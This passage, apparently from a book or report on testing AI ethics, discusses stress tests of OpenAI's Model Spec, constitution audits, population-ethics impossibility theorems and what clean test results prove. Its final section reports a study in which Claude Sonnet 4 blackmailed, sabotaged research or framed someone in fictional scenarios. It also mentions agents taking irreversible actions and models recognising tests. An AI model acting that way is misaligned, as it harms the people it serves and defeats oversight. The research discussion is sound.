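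If a specification contradicts itself in some case, no answer can comply with it. So if the judges rightly accept even one answer, the specification doesn't contradict itself there. By this standard, nearly 95% of the requests that most divided OpenAI's models revealed no contradiction. The other 5.1% may reveal contradictions, but a compliant answer might exist that none of the five models gave. The judges may also have called some of the models' answers to these requests ambiguous without finding that they broke a rule.

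Zhang and colleagues argue that complete failure, where all five answers to a request are flagged, is especially revealing when the answers vary, because variety should make it more likely that at least one complies. The comparison with random requests supports this only weakly. Among requests with at least one flagged answer, the judges flagged all five answers for 11 of 239 (4.6%) in the random sample and 51 of 821 (6.2%) in the sample that divided OpenAI's models. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. Most of the increase in complete failures accompanies a general increase in flagged answers, as one would expect if the requests that divided the models were simply harder.

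### Contradictions, gaps and vague wording

The clearest contradiction that Zhang and colleagues report is between the Model Spec's safety rules and its principle "assume best intentions". When a user asks for information that could be dangerous but also has legitimate research uses, they say that complying breaks the safety rules, while refusing "violates 'assume best intentions' because of potential legitimate use cases".

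This may be a gap rather than a contradiction. The researchers trace the problem to the Model Spec's "Stay in bounds" section, which does not list the risks in question. If it did, a rule about them could take priority over the general advice to trust users. A designer could repair the document by stating which risks justify a refusal, and could also clarify that assuming good intentions does not require a model to grant every request an honest person might make.

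Vague wording causes a different problem. When a user asked about charging different prices in rich and poor regions, one model's answer stressed fairness and another's stressed business considerations. The judges found that both answers violated the instruction to take an objective point of view. But people who disagree about fair pricing will probably also disagree about what counts as an objective answer.

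All five OpenAI models can also agree on an answer that breaks the rules. They all refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the Model Spec says that no topic is off limits and that models should present views from any point on a spectrum of opinion. Zhang and colleagues compare this with an example in the Model Spec, in which the model should help write a business plan for a tobacco company without moralising. The comparison is imperfect, since the business plan can be accurate, whereas the vaccine essay would have to argue for a false claim. The Model Spec still needs to make clear whether a model may write a one-sided essay when a user asks for one.

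### Does disagreement reveal a fault in the document?

In a shorter summary of the study, Zhang and colleagues reason that models trained on similar principles should not differ dramatically unless those principles contain contradictions or ambiguities. This reasoning applies best to the five OpenAI models. A disagreement between Claude and Grok is weak evidence about OpenAI's document, because neither model was trained to follow it.

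Even OpenAI's models may disagree because of how the company trained them. The five differ in size and age, and only some reason at length before answering. OpenAI acknowledges that training can lag behind changes to the Model Spec and can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with it. An older model may therefore break a clear rule that a newer one follows. Random variation in each model's answers probably adds to the disagreement, since the formula uses a single score for each model. In their summary, the researchers accept that they cannot attribute the differences solely to faults in the specification.

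The judges are another source of error. On average, two judges agreed about whether to flag an answer 72.3% of the time. This sounds high, but the judges flagged about 40% of answers overall, and judges who flagged answers at random at that rate would agree 0.4² + 0.6² = 52% of the time. Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, is then

(72.3 − 52) / (100 − 52) ≈ 0.42,

where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance. The choice of voting rule therefore matters a great deal. In the group with the highest disagreement, the share of requests with all five answers flagged was 9.7% by majority vote but 49.4% if an objection from any one judge was enough.

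Some of the judges' disputes seem to come from the Model Spec itself. A parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied one. OpenAI's o3 found no violation, because the curriculum contained nothing false. Claude 4 Sonnet judged that deliberately leaving out two well-established theories violated the requirement to be accurate. In another case, a user asked a model to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in slang and emojis, and the model declined. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted the refusal because the Model Spec lets a model push back like a conscientious employee, but Claude 4 Sonnet cited a rule that lets users have their own material transformed.

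Thoughtful people could disagree about these cases too. The researchers report that most of the disputes they checked came from different interpretations of the principles, not from carelessness. But they didn't have a panel of people judge the same answers, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement would remain among human readers.

A specification may also leave a choice open on purpose. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build weapons for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a gun from household items. Some models suggested safer forms of protection, while others only refused, and the judges accepted all the answers. Zhang and colleagues think the specification lacks detail here because it does not distinguish a useful refusal from a useless one. But a rule that permits several answers is no more contradictory than one that lets a rescuer choose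 between two roofs with the same number of people on them. The developer has to decide whether the difference between the refusals matters enough to justify another rule.

An experiment could test whether models disagree because of faults in the document or in the models themselves. Researchers could put the current text in several models' instructions and record their answers to a set of disputed requests, then clarify one passage and repeat the requests. Each model's training would be the same both times, so if the models disagreed less after the change, the old wording was probably part of the problem.

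### Auditing one statement at a time

*How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* (2026) splits Anthropic's constitution into 205 individually testable statements and OpenAI's Model Spec into 197. An automated auditor called Petri then pressures the model over several turns of conversation to violate a statement. A separate search looks for single prompts that cause failures Petri misses. Finally, the audit checks the flagged conversations against the relevant document.

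The audit covered seven models per document and found large improvements between generations:

| Document | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution | Claude Sonnet 4: 15.0% violations | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 2.0% |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | GPT-4o: 11.7% violations | GPT-5.2, medium reasoning: 3.6% |

The severity of the worst violation by an OpenAI model also fell, from 10 out of 10 to 7. Each company's models were tested against a different set of rules, so these figures do not show that Claude is more ethical than GPT. The lower rates are also based on few failures. If each statement counts once, 2.0% of 205 statements is about four failures, and 3.6% of 197 is about seven.

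The researchers could not determine whether the models improved because they were trained on the specifications, because training got better in general, or because they recognised that they were being tested. OpenAI has released its own test suite, Model Spec Evals, which uses a small number of examples to cover as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible. OpenAI also found broad improvement over time, but notes that a small part of it comes from judging older models by newer rules.

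A specification can contradict itself even if the model's violation rate is low. Contradictions involve at least two statements, and a specification with 205 statements has 20,910 pairs. An audit that tests one statement at a time may never produce a situation in which two of them conflict. If it does, the model has to break one of the two, and the audit may count this as the model's failure.

The remaining failures could have either cause. In one group, models made up falsely precise figures, which is probably a flaw in the models, since no sensible principle requires it. Another group involves personas. Suppose a bank tells a model to answer customers as "Megan", and a customer sincerely asks whether Megan is human. A model that says yes follows the bank's instruction but deceives the customer. Anthropic's constitution settles this case, because it allows personas but says Claude should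 never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know.

Models also still take irreversible actions when they work as agents, carrying out tasks with software tools, but in these cases it is harder to say where the fault lies. An agent watching a company's network at night might see what looks like an attack and be unable to reach anyone. Disconnecting the customers might protect them, or it might cut them off because of a routine backup. A rule to prefer cautious actions doesn't settle whether to disconnect them unless it also specifies how strong the evidence of an attack must be.

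### Have developers revised their documents?

OpenAI was already revising the Model Spec in response to outside opinion before the stress test appeared. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it surveyed over 1,000 people about how its models should behave and compared their views with the Spec. The respondents largely agreed with it, and OpenAI changed some passages where they did not. This was a kind of acceptability test of the text rather than of a model.

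Zhang and colleagues tested the April 2025 version, which OpenAI has since replaced several times. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is dated 27 October, three days after the researchers published their summary, so it is unlikely to be a response to their work. An August 2026 update, described in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, a question similar to the one about the vaccine essay.

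The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand human values so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions do not explicitly cover. The Spec now has five central values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI also added clearer guidance on authorisation and trade-offs between goals, and removed most of its detailed rules about style.

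In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new Model Spec with the old one. He found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged and observed that the five values often conflict. He thought many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

At least one new example resolves a real conflict between instructions. A user tells the model not to let them order sweets on impulse, and later asks for a lava cake. The model places the order if the user explicitly withdraws the earlier instruction, and otherwise checks first. Mowshowitz would prefer to let users make such instructions harder to override.

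It is hard to tell whether the stress test influenced any of these changes. OpenAI says that public criticism and ambiguities found in its own testing regularly lead to revisions, so similar changes might have happened anyway. The results of the earlier audit may also not apply to the new document. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported that OpenAI acknowledged current models do not yet fully reflect the new document.

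Anthropic replaced its 2023 constitution in January 2026. One reason, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026), was that Claude had trouble applying the old guidelines to situations they did not cover. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) therefore explains the company's intentions and reasons at length. In *Claude’s Constitution*, Anthropic describes the document as the final authority on its vision for Claude and aims to make all its other guidance and training consistent with it.

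Explaining the reasons for a rule can help a model handle a case nobody foresaw, but it also makes contradictions harder to find. The rules "never reveal a customer's address" and "always answer the police" conflict as soon as an officer asks for an address. If they are replaced with "respect privacy" and "support legitimate investigations", there need not be a conflict, because a reader can interpret each principle in light of the other. Two models could then reach opposite verdicts about the officer's request, and the same text could be used to justify both.

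## Can any moral procedure pass every test?

No consistent procedure can pass every test if the firm moral judgements that testers use to check its verdicts conflict with each other. Philosophers have found such conflicts in judgements about populations of different sizes and about tiny chances of enormous benefits. A developer cannot remove these conflicts by rewriting the procedure's principles, as they could if only two written principles conflicted.

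### The mere addition paradox

Parfit described the best-known example in *Reasons and Persons*. Take three populations, and measure welfare so that any life above zero is worth living:

| Population | Members | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 million people at 100 | 1.0 billion | 100 |
| A+ | 10 million at 100 and 10 million at 20 | 1.2 billion | 60 |
| B | 20 million at 70 | 1.4 billion | 70 |

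A+ seems at least as good as A, because it only adds people whose lives are worth living and harms nobody. B seems better than A+, because it has the same number of people, a higher total, a higher average and perfect equality. It follows that B is better than A.

Some people could accept that, but the same reasoning applies to B. We can add 20 million people with 20% of everyone else's welfare, then bring everybody to 49. Each round doubles the population and cuts welfare by 30%. After 13 rounds there are about 82 billion people with welfare just below 1. By this reasoning, that population is better than A, which is the repugnant conclusion. *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (Arrhenius, 2000) paraphrases Parfit's picture of such a life as working on an assembly line, eating potatoes and listening to Muzak.

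One can avoid this by insisting that A is better than B, but then the verdicts form a cycle: A is better than B, B is better than A+, and A+ is at least as good as A. A machine that judged each pair separately could give all three verdicts, passing the acceptability test for each but failing a test of internal consistency. If its verdicts come from a single ranking, it must fail at least one of the acceptability tests.

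Parent and Benzmüller (2023), in *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, checked the paradox with Isabelle, the theorem prover that Singh used for Kant. They translated "A+ is at least as good as A" into "A+ is permitted when the choice is between A and A+", and treated the other judgements similarly. The software proved that the three judgements are inconsistent if "at least as good as" is transitive, meaning that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. Without assuming transitivity, it found a small model in which all three judgements hold.

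Parent and Benzmüller also found that transitivity can be weakened rather than abandoned, for example to acyclicity, which forbids only circles in which every option is strictly better than the next. The three judgements satisfy acyclicity if A+ and A are equally good. But a machine with these preferences would still be open to a money pump. It would pay £10 to move from A+ to B and £10 to move from B to A, and would then be willing to swap A for A+ for free, which would leave it where it started with £20 less.

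The other suggestion, quasi-transitivity, requires only "strictly better" to be transitive. This doesn't help if A, A+ and B are each a single outcome, because A would be better than B and B better than A+, so A would have to be better than A+. The software found a consistent model only because its encoding lets a label such as "A" cover several possible outcomes.

### Arrhenius's impossibility theorems

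Many philosophers reject the judgement about A+, arguing that adding people with poor but worthwhile lives can make things worse. Arrhenius showed that this is not enough to escape. He asked for a ranking of populations by welfare that meets six requirements:

- If two populations are the same size and everyone in one is better off than anyone in the other, it is better.
- If it is bad to add some people who are worse off than everyone already there, it is at least as bad to add a larger number who are worse off still.
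- Enough excellent lives can make up for one slightly bad life. For some number n, adding n excellent lives and one life slightly worse than nothing is at least as good as adding n + 1 lives barely worth living.
- The ranking avoids the repugnant conclusion.
- It is never better to add people with lives worse than nothing than to add people with lives worth living.
- An equal population is never worse than an unequal one of the same size with a lower average.

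Familiar theories each break at least one of these:

| What the procedure maximises | An unwelcome verdict |
|---|---|
| Total welfare | The repugnant conclusion |
| Average welfare | If one person is at 100, add one at −1 (average 49.5) rather than two at 1 (average 34) |
| The sum of each person's welfare minus 10 | Add one person at −50 (counts as −60) rather than 100 people at 9 (count as −100) |
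| The welfare of the worst-off person | Prefer 1,000,001 people at 1 to a million at 100 and one at −1 |
| The best-off person's welfare plus half the next person's, and so on | Prefer two people at 12 and 7 (15.5) to two at 10 (15) |

The theorem proves that no ranking meets all six requirements, including rankings nobody has thought of yet. To see why, suppose that ten excellent lives, at 100, are enough to make up for one slightly bad life, and are also at least as good as any number of lives at 4 or below. (If the true numbers are larger, the populations below grow but the argument stays the same.) The requirements then imply the following:

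| Population | Members | Compared with the next population |
|---|---|---|
| V | 20 at 100, 1 at −1 | At least as good: ten more excellent lives make up for one slightly bad one |
| W | 10 at 100, 11 at 4 | At least as good, as explained below |
| X | 10 at 100, 2,010 at 3 | Better: the same size, with everyone better off |
| Y | 2,020 at 2 | At least as good: equal, and the average is 2 instead of 1.98 |
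| Z | 20 at 100, 2,000 at 1 | At least as good as V: both start with the same 20 people, but Z adds good lives and V adds a bad one |

Showing that W is at least as good as X takes more steps. Ten people at 100 are at least as good as 2,020 people at 4. Those 2,020 people are at least as good as X, because X is unequal and has a lower average, about 3.5. The ten people alone are therefore at least as good as X. If W were worse than X, it would also be worse than the ten people alone, so adding 11 people at 4 to the ten would be bad. But then adding 2,010 people at 3 instead would be at least as bad, which would make W at least as good as X and contradict the assumption that it is worse.

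Following the comparisons from V back to V makes V better than itself, so at least one requirement has to go.

This proof assumes that the ranking compares every pair of populations. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, proved a stronger theorem without assuming this or requiring that the repugnant conclusion be rejected. Two of its five conditions resemble the first and third requirements above. Another is that it can be worth making one of the best-off people slightly worse off to raise enough others to the same level. The fourth is that there is some number of people with bad lives such that adding them is no better than adding any number of people with good lives.

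The fifth condition rules out what Arrhenius calls the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose one population has 10 million people at welfare 100, and another has 10 million people in agony, at −100, plus 2.1 billion people at 1. A procedure that maximises total welfare ranks the second population higher, because its total is 1.1 billion and the first population's is 1 billion. Someone who accepts the repugnant conclusion can still reject the very repugnant one by giving suffering extra weight, but the theorem shows that they must then give up one of the other four conditions.

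Thomas's *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* gives much shorter proofs of the theorems and corrects an apparent problem in the sixth, which Arrhenius favours. Critics have instead questioned the assumption that a finite number of slight steps leads from a wonderful life to a terrible one. If it is false, an excellent life might outrank any number of mediocre ones. A designer who stores welfare as a single ordinary number has in effect accepted the assumption. The alternative is to store several scores and compare the most important one first, much as the robot governor ranked Asimov's laws, but then the smallest difference in that score outweighs any differences in the others.

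### What should a machine do when its ranking is silent?

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) concluded that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not use objective functions in the strict mathematical sense, because these rank every outcome. Such systems include software that allocates doctors' time, laboratory tests and money, and so affects how long people live and how many children they have. Learning the objective from human feedback does not avoid the problem, because the theorems apply at every stage of training to any neural network whose output amounts to a complete ranking.

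One of Eckersley's alternatives is a partial ordering, in which one outcome can be better than another, equal to it or incommensurable with it. He proved that treating only one pair in a cycle as incommensurable is never enough to resolve it. For example, if a machine accepts that A+ is at least as good as A and that B is better than A+, transitivity already commits it to ranking B above A. It could, however, rank B above A+ and treat A as incommensurable with both.

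The machine still has to act when its ordering doesn't rank the options. If it treats unranked options as equally good, it may agree to move from B to A, and then from A to A+. Both moves are allowed, but together they take it from B to something it ranks as worse. If it then pays £10 to return to B, it can repeat the cycle. It could avoid this by remembering B and refusing anything it ranks as worse, but then its verdict on moving from A to A+ would depend on what it had turned down earlier. An invariance test would count that as a failure unless the testers thought that history mattered.

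If a procedure does nothing when its ordering doesn't rank the options, it stays in A if it starts there but moves to B if it starts in A+, so the outcome depends on where it starts. Doing nothing can also be the worst choice, as it was for the smart home that left people in a fire. Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2020), in *Does climate change policy depend importantly on population ethics?*, quote the philosopher John Broome's warning that "climate change will not wait while we sort ourselves out".

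The machine could ask a person instead. But a person asked about A and A+ on Monday, and about A+ and B on Tuesday, may approve both moves and end up in B, even if they would have chosen A over B. Eckersley acknowledged that people easily make chains of decisions like this. He thought none of the available responses was ideal, though some would be workable depending on the application. Software that schedules operations can often wait for a supervisor, but a weapon under attack may not be able to.

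His other alternative is to give each comparison a probability. If some complete ranking is correct, at least one of the three judgements about A, A+ and B is false. The probabilities that they are false must therefore add up to at least 100%, so at least one judgement has at least a one in three chance of being false. In a circle of five comparisons, the minimum is one in five.

Testers can use this to check a model without deciding which judgement is wrong. A model that assigns 90% probability to each of the three judgements, and also accepts transitivity, is inconsistent. Its doubts add up to only 30%, but they should add up to at least 100% because at least one of the judgements must be wrong.

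Assigning probabilities to the judgements doesn't settle what the machine should do either. Suppose it thinks that exactly one of the three judgements is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Then A, A+ and B each have a one-in-three chance of being best. If it picks at random according to these chances, as one of Eckersley's suggested rules requires, it will choose A+ a third of the time, despite being two-thirds sure that B is better. He argued that such choices at least do not systematically favour one objective over the others.

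Eckersley also hoped that uncertainty would make powerful machines safer. He conjectured that machines that are certain about their open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, and that machines that are uncertain about their objectives will not, unless the others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. He proved neither conjecture, and the second is doubtful because a machine trying to resolve its uncertainty through research might want to take everyone else's computers to do it.

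### Tiny chances of enormous benefits

Similar conflicts arise when a machine has to weigh the size of a benefit against its probability. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999<sup>2</sup>, and so on. Each exchange multiplies the prize by ten and reduces its probability by only 0.1%, so each looks like a good deal. After 50,000 exchanges, the ticket is good for 10<sup>50,000</sup> years but has less than one chance in 10<sup>21</sup> of working, so the person almost certainly dies that night.

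Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory for evaluating such gambles has at least one of three unattractive features. On a reckless theory, a chance of a large enough prize is better than any certain benefit, no matter how tiny the chance. On a timid theory, sometimes no increase in the prize can make up for a slight drop in its probability. The remaining theories violate transitivity, so every exchange can count as an improvement even though the last ticket does not rank above the first.

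A machine that maximises the expected number of lives saved is reckless, and a dishonest user could exploit this. Suppose the user says that a payment of £10 will save 10<sup>40</sup> lives. Even if the machine assigns this claim a probability of only one in 10<sup>30</sup>, the expected benefit is ten billion lives.

A designer could prevent this by putting an upper limit on how much any outcome can be worth, but that makes the machine timid. Beckstead and Thomas describe a device that has a 10% chance of being activated and would then save 1,000 lives. A timid theory might hold that this is no worse than a 9.9% chance of saving any number of lives. Suppose engineers can modify the device to save 10,000 lives when activated, except for a 1% failure rate, in which case it saves 999. That seems a clear improvement. A second modification changes the numbers to 100,000 and 998. After 1,000 such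 modifications, the device saves 10<sup>1003</sup> lives when activated or, if it fails, none. The theory has to reject at least one of the modifications or give up transitivity.

An upper limit also makes verdicts depend on facts that seem irrelevant. If enough good things had already happened in remote galaxies, the universe could be so close to the limit that rescuing hundreds of millions of people from extreme poverty would add almost nothing. A procedure with such a limit would fail an invariance test as clearly as one whose verdicts changed with the weather.

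Ignoring all outcomes below some minimum probability is no better. The machine will count a 50% chance of ten happy years if it lists them as one outcome. But those years could go in countless slightly different ways, and if the machine lists each separately, all of them may fall below the minimum, so that it ignores the whole benefit.

### Setting the pass mark

No complete ranking can pass a test suite that requires all of Arrhenius's conditions and checks for consistency. If a procedure gets a perfect score on a suite meant to cover these conditions, the suite must be missing some of the cases that would reveal the conflict. The designer has to decide in advance which failures to allow.

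One option is to accept an unwelcome verdict. *In defence of repugnance* (Huemer, 2008) defends the repugnant conclusion, arguing that the theories devised to avoid it have even more counterintuitive consequences and that several factors may distort the intuition against it. *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021) lists some of these factors. People cannot intuitively grasp very large numbers and are bad at adding up many small benefits. They may also imagine themselves as members of the populations, or mistake a life barely worth living for a bad one.

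A designer who agrees with Huemer can mark the repugnant conclusion as the expected answer and keep the other tests. This approach is definite, but only a partial solution because of Arrhenius's stronger theorem. The reasons for distrusting the intuition also seem weaker for the Very Repugnant Conclusion, since people can see what is wrong with 10 million people in agony without adding up small benefits. Eckersley thought it would be irresponsible to build any of the unwelcome verdicts into a system while there was so much uncertainty and so little political agreement about which to accept.

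A more cautious option is to stop requiring theories to avoid the repugnant conclusion. In a 2021 statement, Zuber and 28 co-authors agree that a theory can imply the conclusion and still be adequate, but they do not endorse the conclusion itself, and they disagree about the reasons. Some argue that theories which imply it may give the same advice as their rivals in every feasible case. Zuber and colleagues also note that Parfit, late in his career, called his own earlier reasoning a mistake, because one cannot reject strong arguments merely by claiming that their conclusions are implausible.

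On this approach, the designer still runs the test and records the result, but a bad result doesn't disqualify the procedure, and performance on realistic cases counts for more. This is sensible for software that allocates hospital beds but riskier for a machine that could create vast numbers of digital minds. A more powerful machine could bring about more of the imaginary cases, and something like the Golem Genie could bring about nearly all of them.

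If the designer gives up completeness, they have to specify when the machine may give no verdict. Giving no verdict on A versus B might count as a pass. But a machine that gave no verdict on whether it is better for everyone to be better off would be nearly as worrying as one that gave the wrong answer. Giving up transitivity instead would allow the machine to accept all three judgements about A, A+ and B. The designer would then have to test sequences of choices as well as single ones, to make sure that nobody could lead the machine through a cycle of choices that left it worse off.

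The designer could also spread the machine's confidence over several theories and have it maximise expected value across them. But Beckstead and Thomas argue that an agent who handles moral uncertainty this way becomes reckless if it has any confidence at all in a reckless theory. Suppose a machine has 99% confidence in a theory on which no outcome is worth more than 1,000 lives, and 1% confidence in a theory on which every life counts equally without limit. It can save 1,000 lives for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10<sup>20</sup>. If the two theories measure value on the same scale, the certain rescue is better by about 1,000 lives on the first theory, which counts as 990 after weighting by confidence. The gamble is better by about 100 million lives on the second, which counts as a million. The machine therefore takes the gamble, even though it will almost certainly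 save nobody.

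## What does passing the tests establish?

A designer who has decided which failures to allow still has to judge what a clean result shows. Suppose a machine judges 3,000 cases and gives no absurd verdicts. It may never give one, or it may give them too rarely for any to appear in 3,000 cases.

### What 3,000 clean cases show

If a machine returns absurd verdicts at a rate p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so when a test finds no absurd verdicts, statisticians treat 3/n as a 95% upper limit on the failure rate. For 3,000 cases the limit is 0.1%, or about 1,000 absurd verdicts in every million.

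Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, at a time when some were reporting series of operations without any deaths or complications. A surgeon who has performed 100 operations without a serious accident can rule out, with 95% confidence, only accident rates above 3%.

The rule applies only to independent cases. If a tester writes 100 dilemmas and rewords each 30 times, and the machine treats all versions of a dilemma alike, the 3,000 verdicts count as only 100 independent results and the limit rises to 3%. The limit also doubles if testers notice only half of the absurd verdicts.

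The limit also applies only to cases that arise in the same way as the test cases. Suppose a hospital tests a machine on 3,000 of its patients' questions, chosen at random, and 1% of the questions concern patients who cannot give consent. The test would include only about 30 of these, so a machine that gave absurd answers to 5% of such questions would still have about a one-in-five chance of passing. The hospital's 0.1% limit would therefore be a poor guide to how often the machine gives absurd answers in a ward full of unconscious patients.

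Testers can instead search deliberately for failures, as Delphi's users did. If they find one absurd verdict in 3,000 attempts, they know the fault exists, but it could affect one ordinary question in a thousand or one in a billion. If they find none, how reassuring that is depends on their skill at searching, which no formula measures. But a search can find faults that random sampling would almost certainly miss. To bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to one in a million by sampling, testers would need about three million cases with no absurd verdicts.

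The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. The exception is a program with few enough possible inputs to test them all, such as MedEthEx with its 18 cases. A proof can cover infinitely many cases, but only those its model includes.

LaCroix and Luccioni (2025) drew a stronger conclusion in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics*. They argued that current approaches cannot benchmark ethics, even if there are moral facts to measure against, because a machine can meet endless rare situations that are missing from its training data. This seems too strong, since drug trials also miss rare side effects and are still worth running. They are right, however, that the stakes differ between machines. A chess program that meets an unfamiliar position can at worst lose a game, but a failure rate below 0.1% is not reassuring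 if one absurd verdict could kill thousands of people.

### When agreement is evidence of truth

The judgements behind an acceptability test could be wrong, however many cases testers use. A defender might reply that these judgements fit well with one another and with the machine's principles. How strongly this fit supports the judgements depends on where they came from.

Suppose ten people are equally likely to have committed a theft, and John is one of them. A witness has a 60% chance of naming John if he did it and a 10% chance if he did not. After one witness names him, the probability that he is guilty rises from 10% to 40%. After a second, independent witness names him, it rises to 80%. But if the second witness just repeats the first, it stays at 40%. And if both witnesses pick names at random, it stays at 10%, even though both name John.

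The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes a general proof of this last point. If independent reports have no credibility individually, their agreement adds none, although agreement can strengthen support that already exists.

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in 2003 that no measure of coherence guarantees that a more coherent set of claims is more likely to be true, even when the sources are independent and partly reliable. A made-up example shows why. It has two stories, each consisting of three claims, and a separate source reports each claim.

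| | Story 1 | Story 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reports: all three claims true | 10% | 10% |
| Exactly one false | 20% | 0% |
| Exactly two false | 0% | 90% |
| All three false | 70% | 0% |
| All true, after reports from weak sources | 35% | 31% |
| All true, after reports from strong sources | 83% | 92% |

A weak source here is twice as likely to report a claim if it is true as if it is false, and a strong source is ten times as likely. With weak sources, Story 1 is more probable, because it is usually false only if all three sources are wrong. With strong sources, Story 2 is more probable, because they rarely make several mistakes at once, and a single mistake is enough to make Story 1 false but not Story 2. So whichever story a coherence measure ranks higher, the other is more probable at some level of source reliability.

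Erik Olsson reached a similar result in 2005 for two witnesses who report the same thing. Unless a measure of coherence gives every pair of matching reports the same score, one can choose the witnesses' chance of being reliable so that a more coherent pair is less likely to be true.

Coherence can still be useful despite these results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, computer simulations suggest that the more coherent set of claims is usually also the more probable one, on almost all established measures of coherence. Hartmann and Trpin's *Why Coherence Matters* proposes a new measure and argues that it is a particularly good indicator of truth. Incoherence is often a good reason to revise one's beliefs. A tester learns more from finding a contradiction than from finding none, because a contradiction means that at least one verdict is false, while verdicts that are all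 false can still be consistent.

Some critics doubt that moral judgements are even partly reliable, because natural selection favoured beliefs that helped people survive, whether or not those beliefs were true. Kauppinen and Hirvelä (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, reply that evolution may have pushed people towards some true beliefs, such as that pain is bad and survival is good. To show that it pushed them towards false ones, a critic has to rely on moral judgements too. This reply works better for very general judgements than for fine distinctions between trolley cases, which framing and order can affect.

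It is harder to ensure that people's judgments are independent. Williamson (2023), in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, points out that all humans may share the same mental shortcuts, which can produce the same mistake in everyone. He compares this to an experiment with a hidden flaw, which gives the same wrong result in every laboratory that repeats it. If a thousand people reject the surgeon's plan, their verdicts therefore don't count as a thousand independent pieces of evidence against it.

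Testers can partly make up for this by choosing judges who are likely to make different mistakes. For example, if donors and patients awaiting transplants both accept a rule about organ donation, self-interest probably doesn't explain their agreement, though a deeper shared bias might.

### Fitting a theory to the test

A designer can also make a procedure pass by adjusting it until it agrees with every judgement in the test. Suppose fair compensation for a late train is £1 an hour. People correctly judge that passengers deserve £1, £2 and £3 for delays of one, two and three hours, but they mistakenly say £5 for four hours. A cubic formula can match all four judgements exactly, but it gives £94 for a ten-hour delay. The straight line that best fits the judgements misses all four slightly but gives £12.50 for the ten-hour delay, much closer to the correct £10.

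Scientists call this mistake overfitting. Williamson explains that a formula with enough adjustable parts fits wrong data as easily as right data, so its fit never reveals errors in the data. By contrast, a flat rate of £1 an hour matches three of the judgements but not the fourth, which is a reason to re-examine the fourth.

Powers applies this warning to ethics in *Moral Overfitting*. Philosophers who look for moral laws without exceptions revise a rule whenever they find a counterexample. Powers thinks they often also build models, which predict what is right or wrong in a case and can be useful even if not exactly true. A model should not follow its data too closely, because some of the data may be mistaken. A ban on taking organs "from patients who came in for tests" is like an extra term added to a formula to make it fit the data more closely.

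Morality may be too complicated for a simple theory to be right. A designer should therefore be open to amendments, but should test each one on cases that were not used to write it. Kauppinen and Hirvelä note that many versions of reflective equilibrium let people decide for themselves whether a revision is an arbitrary way to save a favourite principle. Testing on new cases helps with this weakness because it provides a check that does not depend on the designer's opinion of the revision.

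Giving up a theory at the first counterexample is risky too, because if the judgement against it is mistaken, people may reject a correct theory and never return to it. Williamson recommends methods that work despite some errors in the data and help identify those errors later.

### Training a model on the test

Developers of language models face the same danger when they train a model on cases that resemble the test. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026) used fictional scenarios in which a model working on its own could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples and measured how often it took such opportunities. Set sizes are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

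| Training examples | Size | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios in which it also discusses its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations advising users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

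Training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can leave testers worse off, because the problem stops showing up on one test but remains elsewhere. The model trained on giving advice did better on both the test and an audit. In its training conversations, a user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice, so it could not have learned to pass the test by copying the right actions.

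In most of these conversations, the quality of the explanation seems to have mattered more than the quantity. Before training, a model rewrote each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution more closely. Without this step, misbehaviour on the test was 19% instead of about 1%.

The researchers tried many sets of examples, compared their scores on the same test, and chose the set with the best score, which is a mild way of fitting to the test. The separate audit makes it less likely that the improvement came only from this choice, but it was a single additional check. Kutasov and colleagues accept that even a score of 0% does not guarantee safety in other situations, and Anthropic describes evaluations of this kind as only proxies for real-world misbehaviour.

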